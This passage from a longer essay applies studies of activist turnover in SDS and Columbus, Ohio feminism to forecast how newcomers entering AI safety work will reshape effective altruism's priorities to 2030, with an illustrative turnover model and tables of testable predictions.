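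The newcomers' lack of political education may still have made Progressive Labor more influential, because people without a developed theory of their own would have found a ready-made one useful. This is hard to prove, but Sale observes that SDS borrowed the word "imperialism" from Marxist groups for want of a better one.

The growing radicalism is easier to explain as a period effect, because founders moved in the same direction as newcomers. In 1962 the founders thought they needed liberal allies. In April 1965 Paul Potter, the SDS president and a member of the older circle, told marchers in Washington that they had to change the whole system that produced the war. Sale judges that Oglesby's speech that November was no more radical. Students outside SDS changed too. In May 1970, after the United States sent troops into Cambodia and National Guardsmen shot students dead at Kent State University,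 a Harris poll found that 58% of students had taken part in protests, though little of SDS remained to organise them.

The factions all opposed the war, so anger at it can't be what divided them. They were fighting over whether workers or young people would make a revolution, and a student who had joined in 1965 to stop the bombing of Vietnam had probably never been asked that question.

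## The women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, 1969 to 1992

Newcomers to Students for a Democratic Society took most of its national offices within a year and a half. Feminists in Columbus, Ohio, a medium-sized city with a large state university, experienced turnover over a much longer period. Women joined the movement in small groups from 1969 on, and many of the early ones stayed active. By 1992, women with quite different ideas of feminism were working alongside each other. The sociologist Nancy Whittier used their history to build a theory of how turnover changes a movement.

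### Whittier's three propositions

When Whittier wrote in the 1990s, sociologists had two main ways of explaining why long-lived movements persist or change. Some looked outside the movement, at whether the government was vulnerable to pressure and whether powerful people would help. Others looked at organisations, and at how their structure and culture keep members committed through lean years. *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* adds the people who pass through a movement, in three propositions:

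1. The collective identity of a cohort of activists stays consistent over time, which gives the movement continuity.
2. Cohorts form different collective identities, because conditions inside and outside the movement differ when they enter.
3. Cohort replacement therefore contributes to change in the movement.

The third follows from the first two as long as the mix of cohorts changes. If women who joined in 1970 keep their idea of feminism and women who joined in 1980 form a different one, the movement changes as the second group grows, even if nobody changes her mind. Whittier says only that replacement "contributes" to change, so the theory allows for other causes, such as persuasion and outside events.

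The first proposition is about identity, which is narrower than a person's views. *Identity Politics, Consciousness Raising, and Visibility Politics*, a later handbook chapter by Whittier, describes feminists redefining what it meant to be a woman and working out how to practise that identity in daily life. A woman could decide that a rape crisis centre needed her more than a health clinic did and still think of herself as the same kind of feminist. Similarly, effective altruists who took up AI after joining may have kept their identity as people who go wherever they can do the most good.

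This makes the proposition more plausible, but also harder to refute. A researcher who decides afterwards what counts as a change of identity can describe almost any change of mind as a new application of the old one. A fair test would require specifying in advance which changes count. For an effective altruist, no longer comparing causes might count, but moving from malaria to AI would not.

### Four micro-cohorts in fifteen years

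Whittier drew on documents from the movement's organisations and interviews with both veterans and younger feminists. *Feminist Generations* (Whittier, 1995), the book from which the article grew, covers radical groups such as the Women's Action Collective, Women Against Rape and the Fan the Flames bookstore, as well as more conventional ones such as the local branch of the National Organization for Women (NOW).

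Whittier divides the women who joined between 1969 and 1984 into four micro-cohorts.

| Micro-cohort | Joined | What they found | What they mainly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiators | 1969–1971 | Student protest, a left run largely by men, and hardly any feminist groups | Started discussion groups and protests |
| Founders | 1972–1973 | A young movement with few lasting institutions | Built organisations |
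| Joiners | 1974–1978 | Established groups and a growing lesbian feminist community | Expanded the groups and the community around them |
| Sustainers | 1979–1984 | Less money and more opposition | Kept the surviving groups going |

The initiators had often been active in the civil rights movement or the New Left, the student left that included SDS. They spoke of "women's liberation" and tended to see it as one part of a wider revolution. They also had to persuade other activists that women needed a movement of their own. A woman who arrived in 1975 didn't have to make that argument, because there was already a feminist bookstore and a collective she could join. For many of the joiners, being a feminist had more to do with belonging to a community of women, and lesbian feminism was central to that community. The sustainers joined when it was hard just to keep a feminist organisation open.

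These differences arose within one generation, as usually defined. A sustainer might have been born only a few years after an initiator, or even before her. Whittier argues that the movement changed because each new group met a different political situation. Romsted (2006), a reader's review of the book, contrasts this explanation with two familiar ones, that the women grew up and abandoned their radicalism or that feminism had already achieved its goals.

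Some of the differences may have come from who joined rather than what happened to them afterwards. Starting a feminist group in 1969 probably appealed to confident women who already knew how to organise a protest. Joining a well-run collective in 1976 took less nerve, so it could attract women who would never have started one. Interviews alone can't easily separate the two explanations, because under either, women who joined at different times would describe feminism differently. A researcher would need to know what the women were like before they joined.

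The short periods are also a reason for caution, because anyone who knows a movement's history can find a turning point every two or three years and describe the recruits on either side of it as distinct. One check would be to remove the dates from the interviews and ask someone else to sort them by how the women describe feminism. If the groups matched the four micro-cohorts, the boundaries would be hard to dismiss as the product of hindsight.

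### What organisations and political openings do

In Whittier's theory, turnover works together with organisations and political opportunities. These opportunities affect what newcomers learn to expect. In 1972 Congress sent the Equal Rights Amendment, a constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women, to the states for approval, and in 1973 the Supreme Court established a right to abortion. A woman who joined in those years could reasonably think feminists would soon win. By 1982 Ronald Reagan was president and the amendment had failed, so a new recruit might have hoped only to protect what the movement had already won.

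Organisations affect whether the cohorts meet. A rape crisis centre that trains volunteers every year puts newcomers beside veterans, who can teach them and argue with them. When a centre closes, the next women who care about the issue have to start again, and are likely to build something that reflects their own ideas. SDS had plenty of newcomers in 1965 but hardly any experienced members on campus. The Temperance Union had the opposite problem, with veterans still in charge long after the conditions that shaped them had gone.

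The national movement took different forms in different cities, so a recruit's first impression of feminism depended heavily on where she lived. Clio Visualizing History's *Grassroots Activism* describes feminists in Dayton, another Ohio city, who from 1969 set up childcare cooperatives, a women's centre and an abortion referral service without direction from any national body. Liberal feminists, who sought legal equality through groups like NOW, were much less distinct from radical ones in Dayton than historians' usual division suggests. In Columbus, the NOW chapter put equality at work and awareness of rape ahead of the Equal Rights Amendment, the national organisation's main cause.

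Veterans could also keep their commitments after their organisations faded. Whittier describes radical feminists taking part in women's studies departments, AIDS education and self-help groups, and treats bookstores, music festivals and writers' workshops as part of the movement too. Counting only the members of the old collectives would have missed much of this activity, just as counting effective altruism's members would miss someone who left the movement for a government job on AI but still chose her work by its principles.

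### The quarrel over the "third wave"

In 1992, the last year of Whittier's study, the writer Rebecca Walker published the article *Becoming the Third Wave*. Commentators were saying that young women no longer needed feminism, and Walker replied, "I am not a postfeminist feminist. I am the Third Wave." The name also separated her generation from the second wave, the feminists of the 1960s and 1970s.

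*Conceptualising Generational Dynamics in Feminist Movements* (Cullen and Fischer, 2014) describes the dispute that followed. Some who took up the new name complained that older feminists had neglected women of colour and could not see how austere and controlling they seemed to young people. Defenders of the second wave replied that Black and other minority feminists had been active throughout the earlier period, and that the critics' account of a naive, mostly white movement wrongly left them out.

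Younger feminists worked in organisations that older women had founded and used many of the same tactics, and neither generation drove the other out, though scholars still disagreed about whether the third wave continued the second or opposed it. Even the quarrel between the generations depended on the older movement's success, because young women could define themselves against feminism only once it was established.

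Older feminists had their own story, that a united and committed movement had broken up and lost its politics. Jonathan Dean, whom Cullen and Fischer discuss, found that people in Britain kept saying young women had no interest in feminism even as young women were visibly reviving it. If veterans call only activism like their own "feminist", they will report a decline even if newcomers are active in other ways. Early effective altruists could make the same mistake if they judge AI safety groups by how many members give to charity or avoid meat, although these habits may also be good evidence of what the newcomers value.

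The sociologist Jo Reger's research in several American communities suggests that such quarrels are more likely where feminism is widely accepted. In those communities, younger women could manage without the older ones and drew the sharpest boundaries, while in communities hostile to feminism the generations tended to work together. This fits the idea that people quarrel among themselves when they are safe, but Reger studied only a few places, which differed in many other ways. If the same pattern holds for effective altruism, the attacks on it in 2026 might push AI safety entrants and older effective altruists together. However, AI safety entrants can escape some of the hostility by keeping their distance from effective altruism, whereas critics in a hostile town could attack a young feminist whatever she called herself.

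Reger also rejects the idea that one generation replaces another. Cullen and Fischer describe feminist generations as overlapping and producing both cooperation and dissent. Newcomers can therefore change a movement while others still hold its older identity and are ready to defend it.

### Do activists stay the same?

Whittier's first proposition rests largely on what women said about themselves years later. A woman describing in 1990 what feminism meant to her in 1971 may unintentionally make her earlier views sound closer to her current ones than they were. The sociologist Foster interviewed 33 women who had been active in the second wave and studied how they construct their current political identities, partly through the meanings they now give to political change. If people keep rebuilding their identities in this way, some of the consistency they report could be a recent construction.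 The documents Whittier used are a useful check because members wrote them at the time, but a collective's statement is better evidence of what the group agreed on than of what each member believed.

The women available for interview are also a selected group. Former radicals who had become conservative or lost interest would have been harder to find and less likely to agree to an interview. We would like to compare activists with similar people who never became activists, and to know what both groups were like before the activists joined the movement.

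Doug McAdam came close to this in his study of the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign. Volunteers had filled in long applications before they went to Mississippi, and McAdam found those of more than 700 people who took part, as well as those of people who were accepted but withdrew before the summer. Both groups had wanted to go, so the "no-shows" are a much better comparison than students who had never applied.

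*The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (McAdam, 1989) surveyed 212 volunteers and 118 no-shows about two decades after the campaign. The two groups had held similar political views when they applied. By the 1980s the volunteers were further to the left and more active in social movements. They also tended to earn less and were less likely to be married. The no-shows had not generally become conservatives, but the summer seems to have changed the course of the volunteers' lives.

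McAdam's earlier work had found that those who went to Mississippi already had more experience of activism and more friends who were going, so part of the later gap may have existed before they went. Fewer than a third of the volunteers whose applications he found are in the follow-up, and those who had lost interest in politics may have been the least likely to answer.

A lasting gap also doesn't prove that the volunteers stayed the same. If they had scored 9 out of 10 for radicalism in 1964 and 7 in 1984, while the no-shows went from 8 to 6, the volunteers would have stayed one point ahead even though both groups had changed. *Residues of a Movement* (1987), by the political scientist M. Kent Jennings, reports a similar pattern. Jennings followed Americans from their last year of high school in 1965 through interviews in 1973 and 1982. Among the college graduates, the former protesters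 had moved to the right by 1982 but were still to the left of classmates who had never protested.

So activists can keep their position relative to other people even if some of their views change. Much of Whittier's theory can still hold in that case, because cohorts whose views shift in parallel will still differ from each other. But we can't then assume that a movement's average views will stay the same until new people join.

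National survey data on feminism support the same conclusion. Using a 1996 survey, Schnittker, Freese and Powell found in *Who are feminists and what do they believe?* (2003) that Americans born between 1936 and 1955, who were young adults during the second wave, were the most likely to call themselves feminists. They were about 40 to 60 years old at the time of the survey. If feminist identification simply rose or fell with age, the oldest or youngest respondents would have been the most likely to use the label. A peak in the middle is easier to explain by what that generation lived through. Birth year also predicted use of the label much better than most other social characteristics, which had little or no connection with it.

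This shows that a label can outlast the period that made it popular, and the evidence extends well beyond Columbus. But a single survey can't show whether the same people had used the label all along.

Freedom Summer was also an extreme experience. Volunteers lived with Black families in a state where white supremacists murdered three campaigners at the start of the summer. An evening reading group on AI risk is unlikely to affect people as deeply, although quitting university or moving across the world for a research job might. Studies of this kind are better evidence about the most committed members of a cohort than about the many who are less involved.

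### New people or a new climate?

If a different political climate led newcomers to change feminism, it might have changed the veterans too. *The Transformation of the U.S. Feminist Movement, 1910-2005*, a dissertation, analyses 4,900 articles from six feminist periodicals. It finds that the movement turned from politics towards individual concerns in the 1920s and again in the 1980s, both times as its surroundings became more hostile. Because a similar shift had happened sixty years earlier, the particular traits of the women who joined in the 1980s can't fully explain it.

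Whittier can accept that the hostile climate mattered, because in her theory it shapes the people who enter the movement. The two accounts differ over whether it also changed the women who were already there. If hostility changed everyone, the feminists of the 1970s should also have become less political under Reagan, but Whittier found that many of them still thought of themselves as radicals. Comparing early and late articles by the same writers in the periodicals could help settle this. So far, the periodicals show that what they published changed, which could have happened because regular contributors wrote differently or because editors found new ones.

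In *A Social Movement Generation* (2011), Neal Caren, Raj Andrew Ghoshal and Vanesa Ribas tried to separate cohort effects from period effects across the United States. They pooled surveys from 1973 to 2008 in which 34,241 respondents reported whether they had attended a protest or signed a petition. Protest could have become more common over those years because Americans of all ages grew used to it, which would be a period effect. It could also have become more common because people who came of age before the 1960s were dying and being replaced by people who had grown up with mass protest, which would be a cohort effect.

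For protest, the researchers found that generation mattered most. Americans who came of age in the 1960s and 1970s were more likely than other generations to have protested, and their reaching adulthood raised the total more than any general spread of protest through society did. As with entry year and length of membership, any such result depends on some assumption about age. With 35 years of data, however, they could at least compare different generations at the same age.

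The result supports Whittier's second and third propositions more than the first. Someone who marched in 1968 can truthfully say 40 years later that she has attended a protest, even if she now regrets it. The answers therefore show who protested when they were young, but almost nothing about whether they kept the identity that went with it. Signing a petition is even weaker evidence, because it takes a minute and people of almost any outlook do it.

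### Millennials and four kinds of movement

In *A New Political Generation*, Milkman (2017) applies Mannheim's ideas to Americans born after 1980 and argues that the internet and the recession after the 2008 financial crisis made them a distinct political generation. Insecure work had been spreading for years and affected everyone, but it most shaped the outlook of people just entering the labour market. Many of them had more education than their parents but worse prospects than they had expected. A period effect can thus shape one cohort more than others.

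The polls that Milkman collected show large differences in outlook between generations. In 2014, 31% of millennials called themselves liberal and 26% conservative. Among baby boomers, then aged 50 to 68, 21% were liberal and 41% conservative. In 2011, 49% of millennials had a positive view of socialism, about twice the share among boomers. Most of these polls are snapshots, so they can't rule out that millennials will move to the right as they age. The boomer figures also show the risk of treating a birth cohort as a body of activists. That generation was known for the protests of the 1960s, and although some former protesters had presumably changed their minds, most boomers had never protested.

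Milkman then compared the four largest left-wing movements led by college-educated millennials. The Dreamers were young immigrants without legal status who campaigned for the right to stay. Occupy Wall Street protested against economic inequality in 2011. Black Lives Matter opposed police violence and racism, and a fourth movement fought sexual assault on university campuses. The four movements differed in who their activists were and how they worked.

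| | Worked for reforms through conventional organisations | Rejected hierarchy and used disruptive protest |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly social outsiders | Dreamers | Black Lives Matter |
| Mostly social insiders | Campaign against campus sexual assault | Occupy Wall Street |

Milkman uses "outsiders" to describe activists who were overwhelmingly people of colour and included many women and sexual minorities. The insiders were typically white and from well-off families. Members of all four movements were comfortable using social media, and Milkman finds that they shared a belief that race, gender, sexuality and class are interconnected. But some wanted a new law, while others thought leaders and legislation were part of the problem.

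These differences are hard to reconcile with any theory that relies mainly on when women entered the movement. An essay in *The Feminist Movement in the 20th Century* goes further and calls generation "perhaps the least powerful" explanation of why feminists differ, because women are in such different positions relative to what the movement has and has not achieved. That is too strong, given how sharply birth year separated feminists from other people in the 1996 survey. But Schnittker and colleagues were explaining who identifies as a feminist, while the essay is about disagreements among people who already do.

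Milkman also groups people by birth, but Whittier groups them by when they joined. Milkman's definition suits new movements, in which nearly everybody is young and joins at the same time, while Whittier's suits movements old enough to have veterans, as effective altruism now does. Neither definition would predict much about two people who start work on AI risk in the same month if one is a student who wants to publish research and the other is a civil servant who wants to write regulations.

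## Forecasts for AI commitments as the membership changes

Whittier argues that new cohorts change a movement. If so, effective altruism's commitments to AI should be shifting now, because so many people working on AI risk are new. Members disagree about the movement's future. Some expect it to fade while AI safety continues without it. Others want it to return to work on malaria and farmed animals. In October 2025, William MacAskill urged it to take up a wider set of questions about a world with advanced AI. Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, predicted in *Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again* (March 2026) that a new generation would revive it.

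### Effective altruism fades

People who expect the movement to fade tend to think it has done its job. As MacAskill describes their view, effective altruism showed them how much AI would matter about ten years before most people noticed. Now that they know which problem to work on, they no longer need a method for comparing problems. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety.

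*5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline* (2025) examines five movements that lost ground after a scandal. Four never recovered, including New Atheism and the Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the American economy. Only the early Quakers recovered, after their leaders agreed on stricter rules in 1666. The paper deliberately includes only movements that had declined, so it can't show how often a scandal leads to decline. Its cases suggest that recovery is rare once decline has set in, though five is a small sample.

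The best reply is that effective altruism is growing. Li and colleagues report that about 58,000 people explored it through the programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2025, up from 47,000 in 2024. Attendance at EA Global, its main conference series, rose from 2,294 to 2,943. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* sets a goal of at least 10–15% further growth in 2026 at every level of involvement.

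The same figures also contain some evidence for the pessimists' view. The number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%, and the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798. A movement that was recruiting well while its veterans lost interest would have similar numbers. A former CEA employee wrote in 2026 that none of the long-standing effective altruists they knew belonged to a local group, and that only a few were active on the Forum.

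This critic thinks CEA's pursuit of growth is part of the problem. From 2018 to 2021 the critic managed CEA's grants to local groups, and judged the groups mainly by examples of members who had landed promising jobs. An organiser who gave career advice therefore knew that a student's decision could affect the group's next grant. CEA can reply that it does hold back, since it chose not to advertise its board of job and training opportunities until it had improved the board. But slower growth wouldn't answer the critic's complaint, which is about what CEA counts as success. If organisers steer people towards the movement's existing conclusions, the movement could double in size and still have few members who would notice if AI stopped being the best cause.

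### A return to global health and animals

*The sad decline of effective altruism* is an essay by an early member of Giving What We Can who helped run a student group in the mid-2010s. The writer wants the movement to return to its original focus on poverty, and argues that years of work on longtermism have produced no practical proposal that is both new and promising.

A return to global health would not need much new money. CEA's Zachary Robinson told the news agency AFP, in a report that eNCA republished, that global health has received much more funding than AI for many years. Turnover might also help bring about a return, if people who worry about AI skip the movement and go straight into AI safety.

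Some of the people who would have to lead a return are drifting away themselves. In the discussion of Reardon's post, a researcher who works outside AI said that their values had not changed, but that the community no longer helped them act on those values. At conferences they mostly met people who could not help with their work. They also cited Forethought, which once brought doctoral students from many fields to Oxford for a month to work on how to set priorities, and now studies the transition to superintelligent AI. They thought someone in global health who can attend two conferences a year might do better to choose global health conferences.

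Another participant replied that funding outside AI was growing fast. Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it already planned to give GiveWell for 2026. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, had directed $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. A careers site had listed 148 jobs in four days, only 10 of them explicitly in AI safety. The researcher conceded overstating the shortage, but said that five years earlier there had been more fellowships and grants for individuals than they could apply to.

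Both may be right. A charity that hands out mosquito nets needs donors, but it can do very well without a community that meets to discuss cause priorities. Global health could keep most of the movement's money while the people who care about it stop taking part in the community.

### MacAskill's wider programme

MacAskill thinks both of these futures would waste the movement. He argues that AI safety organisations mostly neglect many important questions that advanced AI raises, such as how a country could prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect (the subject of AI welfare), and who should own resources in space.

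As rough targets, he proposed that about 30% or more of the movement's teaching cover causes beyond AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health, and that around 15% of members work mainly on such causes, rising to 30% or more over time. He also thinks these causes need effective altruists more than technical safety does, because ordinary incentives now draw people into technical research. He estimated that starting pay at some employers could be around $1 million a year, including shares. Hardly any fellowships train people for the other causes, which remind him of work on AI takeover in about 2014.

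One critic doubted that these problems could be solved in time without pausing AI development for decades. The critic thought that people who had built careers on their proposed solutions would find this hard to admit and might obstruct a pause. MacAskill, who also favours slowing down, replied that the first few months matter most. He argued that stretching a period of explosive AI progress from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve.

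A researcher who already works on some of these questions would not want to double the number of people in the area if all the newcomers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. The researcher thought consequentialists tend to look at individuals and can miss how AI might change a culture or shift power away from people altogether.

The programme has also become harder to defend in public. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. In November 2026, Williams argued that effective altruism is too open to handing the future to AI and too close to the AI companies, and that humanists should take the lead. An effective altruist can reasonably answer that you can ask whether an AI suffers without wanting it to replace anyone. Still, a student choosing between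 AI welfare and cybersecurity will know that cybersecurity is easier to explain to a government employer.

### A revival under new people

Reardon expects the money from Anthropic to set off a burst of new projects, much as FTX's money did in 2022. His deeper reason is that the colleagues he most admires usually tell him they started by wanting to do good, coming across Peter Singer or 80,000 Hours, and working out their own view of the world. He doubts that research jobs with a fixed topic will produce people like that. He thinks effective altruism will be winning when newcomers have wholly eclipsed its Oxford founders. He has a personal interest in being right, because he is starting a project to rebuild the movement's in-person groups.

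One reader asked whether the movement had depended on social conditions that no longer exist. This is close to Whittier's second proposition, under which people who join in 2027 will meet different conditions and become different activists. Another pointed out that it is hard to plan an event when half the potential audience thinks AI is the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is overhyped. Reardon replied that people should come to effective altruism to form their views, so disagreement is welcome. That answer suits a discussion group but doesn't settle what a movement with a limited budget should fund.

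Reardon also claims that if the prospect of transformative AI disappeared, the best effective altruists would start reading about animal welfare the next day. The researcher who works outside AI is a reason to doubt this, because they accept that AI is the most important issue of our time but have no plans to move into it. People like them have spent years on doctorates and jobs in other fields, often because effective altruists advised it a decade ago. If global health specialists stay in their field today despite believing that AI matters more, AI safety specialists may also stay in theirs in 2036, even if they come to believe that another cause matters more.

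### A model of turnover

The following model uses invented inputs to illustrate how quickly newcomers could outnumber the people already in the field. Suppose 1,000 people work in AI safety and 700 of them are effective altruists. Each year 10% of each group leaves, the field as a whole grows by 30%, and 25% of the people who enter consider themselves effective altruists.

In the first year 100 people leave, 70 of them effective altruists. To reach 1,300, the field has to recruit 400 people, 100 of them effective altruists. The field then has 730 effective altruists, 30 more than before, but their share falls from 70% to 56%. After three years the field has 2,197 people and 877 effective altruists, or about 40%.

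A formula gives the share after any number of years:

**Share after t years = q + (s − q) × r^t**

Here s is the starting share, q is the share of entrants who identify, and r is (1 − loss rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate). With these inputs, r is 0.9 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.69. After three years, r^t, the fraction of the field that was there at the start, is 0.33. The share who identify is therefore 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.33, or 40%. If the inputs stayed the same, it would keep falling towards 25%.

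The next table changes one input at a time and shows the result after three years.

| Input changed | People in the field | Effective altruists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,197 | 877 | 40% |
| 10% of entrants identify | 2,197 | 657 | 30% |
| 50% of entrants identify | 2,197 | 1,244 | 57% |
| Field grows 10% a year | 1,331 | 661 | 50% |
| Field grows 50% a year | 3,375 | 1,172 | 35% |
| 5% leave each year | 2,197 | 935 | 43% |
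| 20% leave each year | 2,197 | 780 | 35% |
| Half the field are effective altruists at the start | 2,197 | 732 | 33% |
| A fifth of the effective altruists who stay drop the name each year | 2,197 | 576 | 26% |

Over these ranges, the final share depends most on the share of entrants who identify, which nobody has measured. Two-thirds of the field is new after three years, so a change of 10 percentage points in the share of entrants who identify moves the final share by 6.7 points. The same change in the starting share moves it by only 3.3 points.

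The last row shows how a survey can mismeasure turnover. The number of effective altruists falls by 124, although the same numbers of people enter and leave as in the original version. The drop comes from veterans who stop calling themselves effective altruists, which *The soul of EA is in trouble* says many have already done.

Growth of 30% a year is a moderate assumption. The estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* imply about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, although a curve fitted to technical staff since 2010 gives 21%. At 40%, effective altruists would make up 37% of the field after three years. One critic pointed out that the estimates miss academics who work on AI safety without using the label. These academics are probably less likely than average to be effective altruists, so the starting share may be lower than a count of the best-known organisations suggests.

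Employers also affect who enters the field. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field in 2025. If so, many won't find jobs there. Organisations that prefer to hire effective altruists could keep the movement's share of staff high even if few applicants belong to it.

### How far goals move

A field can replace most of its people and keep its goals. As with survey ratings, the average shifts in proportion to how much newcomers differ from the original members. In the model, 67% of the field is new after three years. If 90% of both original members and entrants want above all to prevent a catastrophe, the share stays at 90%. If only 60% of entrants do, it falls by 20 points (0.67 × 30) to 70%.

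The loss of the effective altruist label may matter even less. Suppose 80% of effective altruists in the field support some policy and 70% of their other colleagues do. If the effective altruists' share of the field drops from 70% to 40%, overall support falls from 77% to 74%, a change few people would notice.

A single forecast for "commitment to AI" is not enough, because entrants may differ from veterans much more in why they care about AI, and in what would make them stop, than in whether they think it is dangerous. Entrants probably agree with veterans about the danger, or they would have chosen another job.

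### What can slow or override turnover

Most people work on what funders will pay for. If new entrants prefer policy work but grants are for technical research, the field will keep producing technical research. Donors from the founding period still supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, so they can keep the old priorities in place long after the staff have changed.

Anthropic's stock market flotation may strengthen this effect. The flotation raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complains that it has made fortunes for employees who are effective altruists, openly or not, or at least curious about the movement. If Shultz is right, effective altruists could become a smaller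 part of the field while controlling more of its money.

Senior posts turn over more slowly than junior ones, as they did in the Temperance Union, and this slows the influence of new members. It does so less when growth is fast, because new organisations need directors and can't all find veterans.

High salaries keep people in AI but can move them from charities to companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith, a researcher, describes leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Nothing suggests that Carlsmith went for the money. But anyone who takes such a job acquires colleagues, and usually shares, that make it harder to conclude later that the company should stop. Williams worries about this kind of closeness. It could change what veterans are willing to support even if none of them left the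 field.

Events can outweigh the effects of turnover. The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risks the company is taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center, report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, which Nolan and Forlini describe, also reached both old and new members. People still change their minds, too. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at October's EA Global, said in the AFP report on eNCA that the movement's turn to AI had once put him off and that he had been "totally wrong".

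### Predictions to 2030

Work on AI risk will probably keep growing whether or not effective altruism does. People enter the field because AI is in the news and there are jobs, and neither depends on the movement. A crash in AI shares threatens this growth more than turnover does, because it could cut donations and salaries at the same time.

The content of the work should change more. Technical safety and policy have employers and training programmes, and attract people with many different motives. AI welfare and the long-term future rely more on effective altruists. Suppose 8% of effective altruists in the field and 2% of everyone else choose these two subjects. In the model, the number of people working on them rises from 62 to about 97 in three years, but their share of the field falls from 6.2% to 4.4%. MacAskill's wider questions could therefore come to look more marginal even if more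 people work on them every year.

People's reasons for caring about AI safety are likely to change the most. Newcomers can want AI to be safe for their own sake or their children's, and Hendrycks and Williams show that people can now argue for caution by attacking the ethics that first led many effective altruists to AI. Arguments about future generations will probably survive within effective altruism but become rarer in the wider AI safety field.

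Members' willingness to drop AI if the evidence changed will probably fall too, though turnover may contribute less to this than Reardon would expect. Entrants who never compared causes have no particular reason to start, but veterans have mortgages and specialised skills, so they may not be much readier to switch causes. *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline* describes how the Technocracy movement lost credibility after repeatedly predicting that the price system would soon collapse. It suggests that AI safety could suffer in the same way if artificial general intelligence has not arrived by the mid-2030s. AI's progress in 2026 makes such a delay look less likely, but it is still unclear who would admit to having been wrong if it happened.

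The table lists an observation that would count against each forecast. The first four forecasts come from members of the movement, and the last four follow from the reasoning above.

| Forecast | What would count against it by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism fades | More people attend EA Global than in 2025 (2,943), and more read and write regularly on the Forum (1,798) |
| It returns to global health and animals | EA Survey respondents still rate AI risk at least as highly as global poverty |
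| It takes up MacAskill's wider questions | Fewer than 15% of members work mainly on them |
| A new generation revives it | People who joined before 2017 still run most of its largest organisations |
| More people work on AI risk | A count by the 2025 method finds fewer than 2,000 full-time workers |
| AI welfare and the long-term future become a smaller share of AI work | Their share of full-time jobs is higher than in 2026 |
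| Fewer people in the field cite future generations | Most people who entered after 2026 give them as their main reason |
| Willingness to drop AI falls | People who entered after 2026 leave for other causes as readily as earlier entrants did after the same time in the field |

Effective altruism is unlikely to fade by 2030, given its recent growth and the money that may be coming. A full return to global health also looks unlikely while AI keeps advancing this fast. MacAskill's and Reardon's hopes are harder to judge, because both depend on persuading busy veterans to spend time on a movement many of them no longer mention.

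Several of these tests need a baseline that doesn't exist yet. Someone would have to ask a random sample of AI safety staff in 2027 when they entered the field, why they do the work and what evidence would make them leave. To distinguish the effects of turnover from those of people changing their minds, they would then have to ask the same people again in 2030, along with newer entrants.
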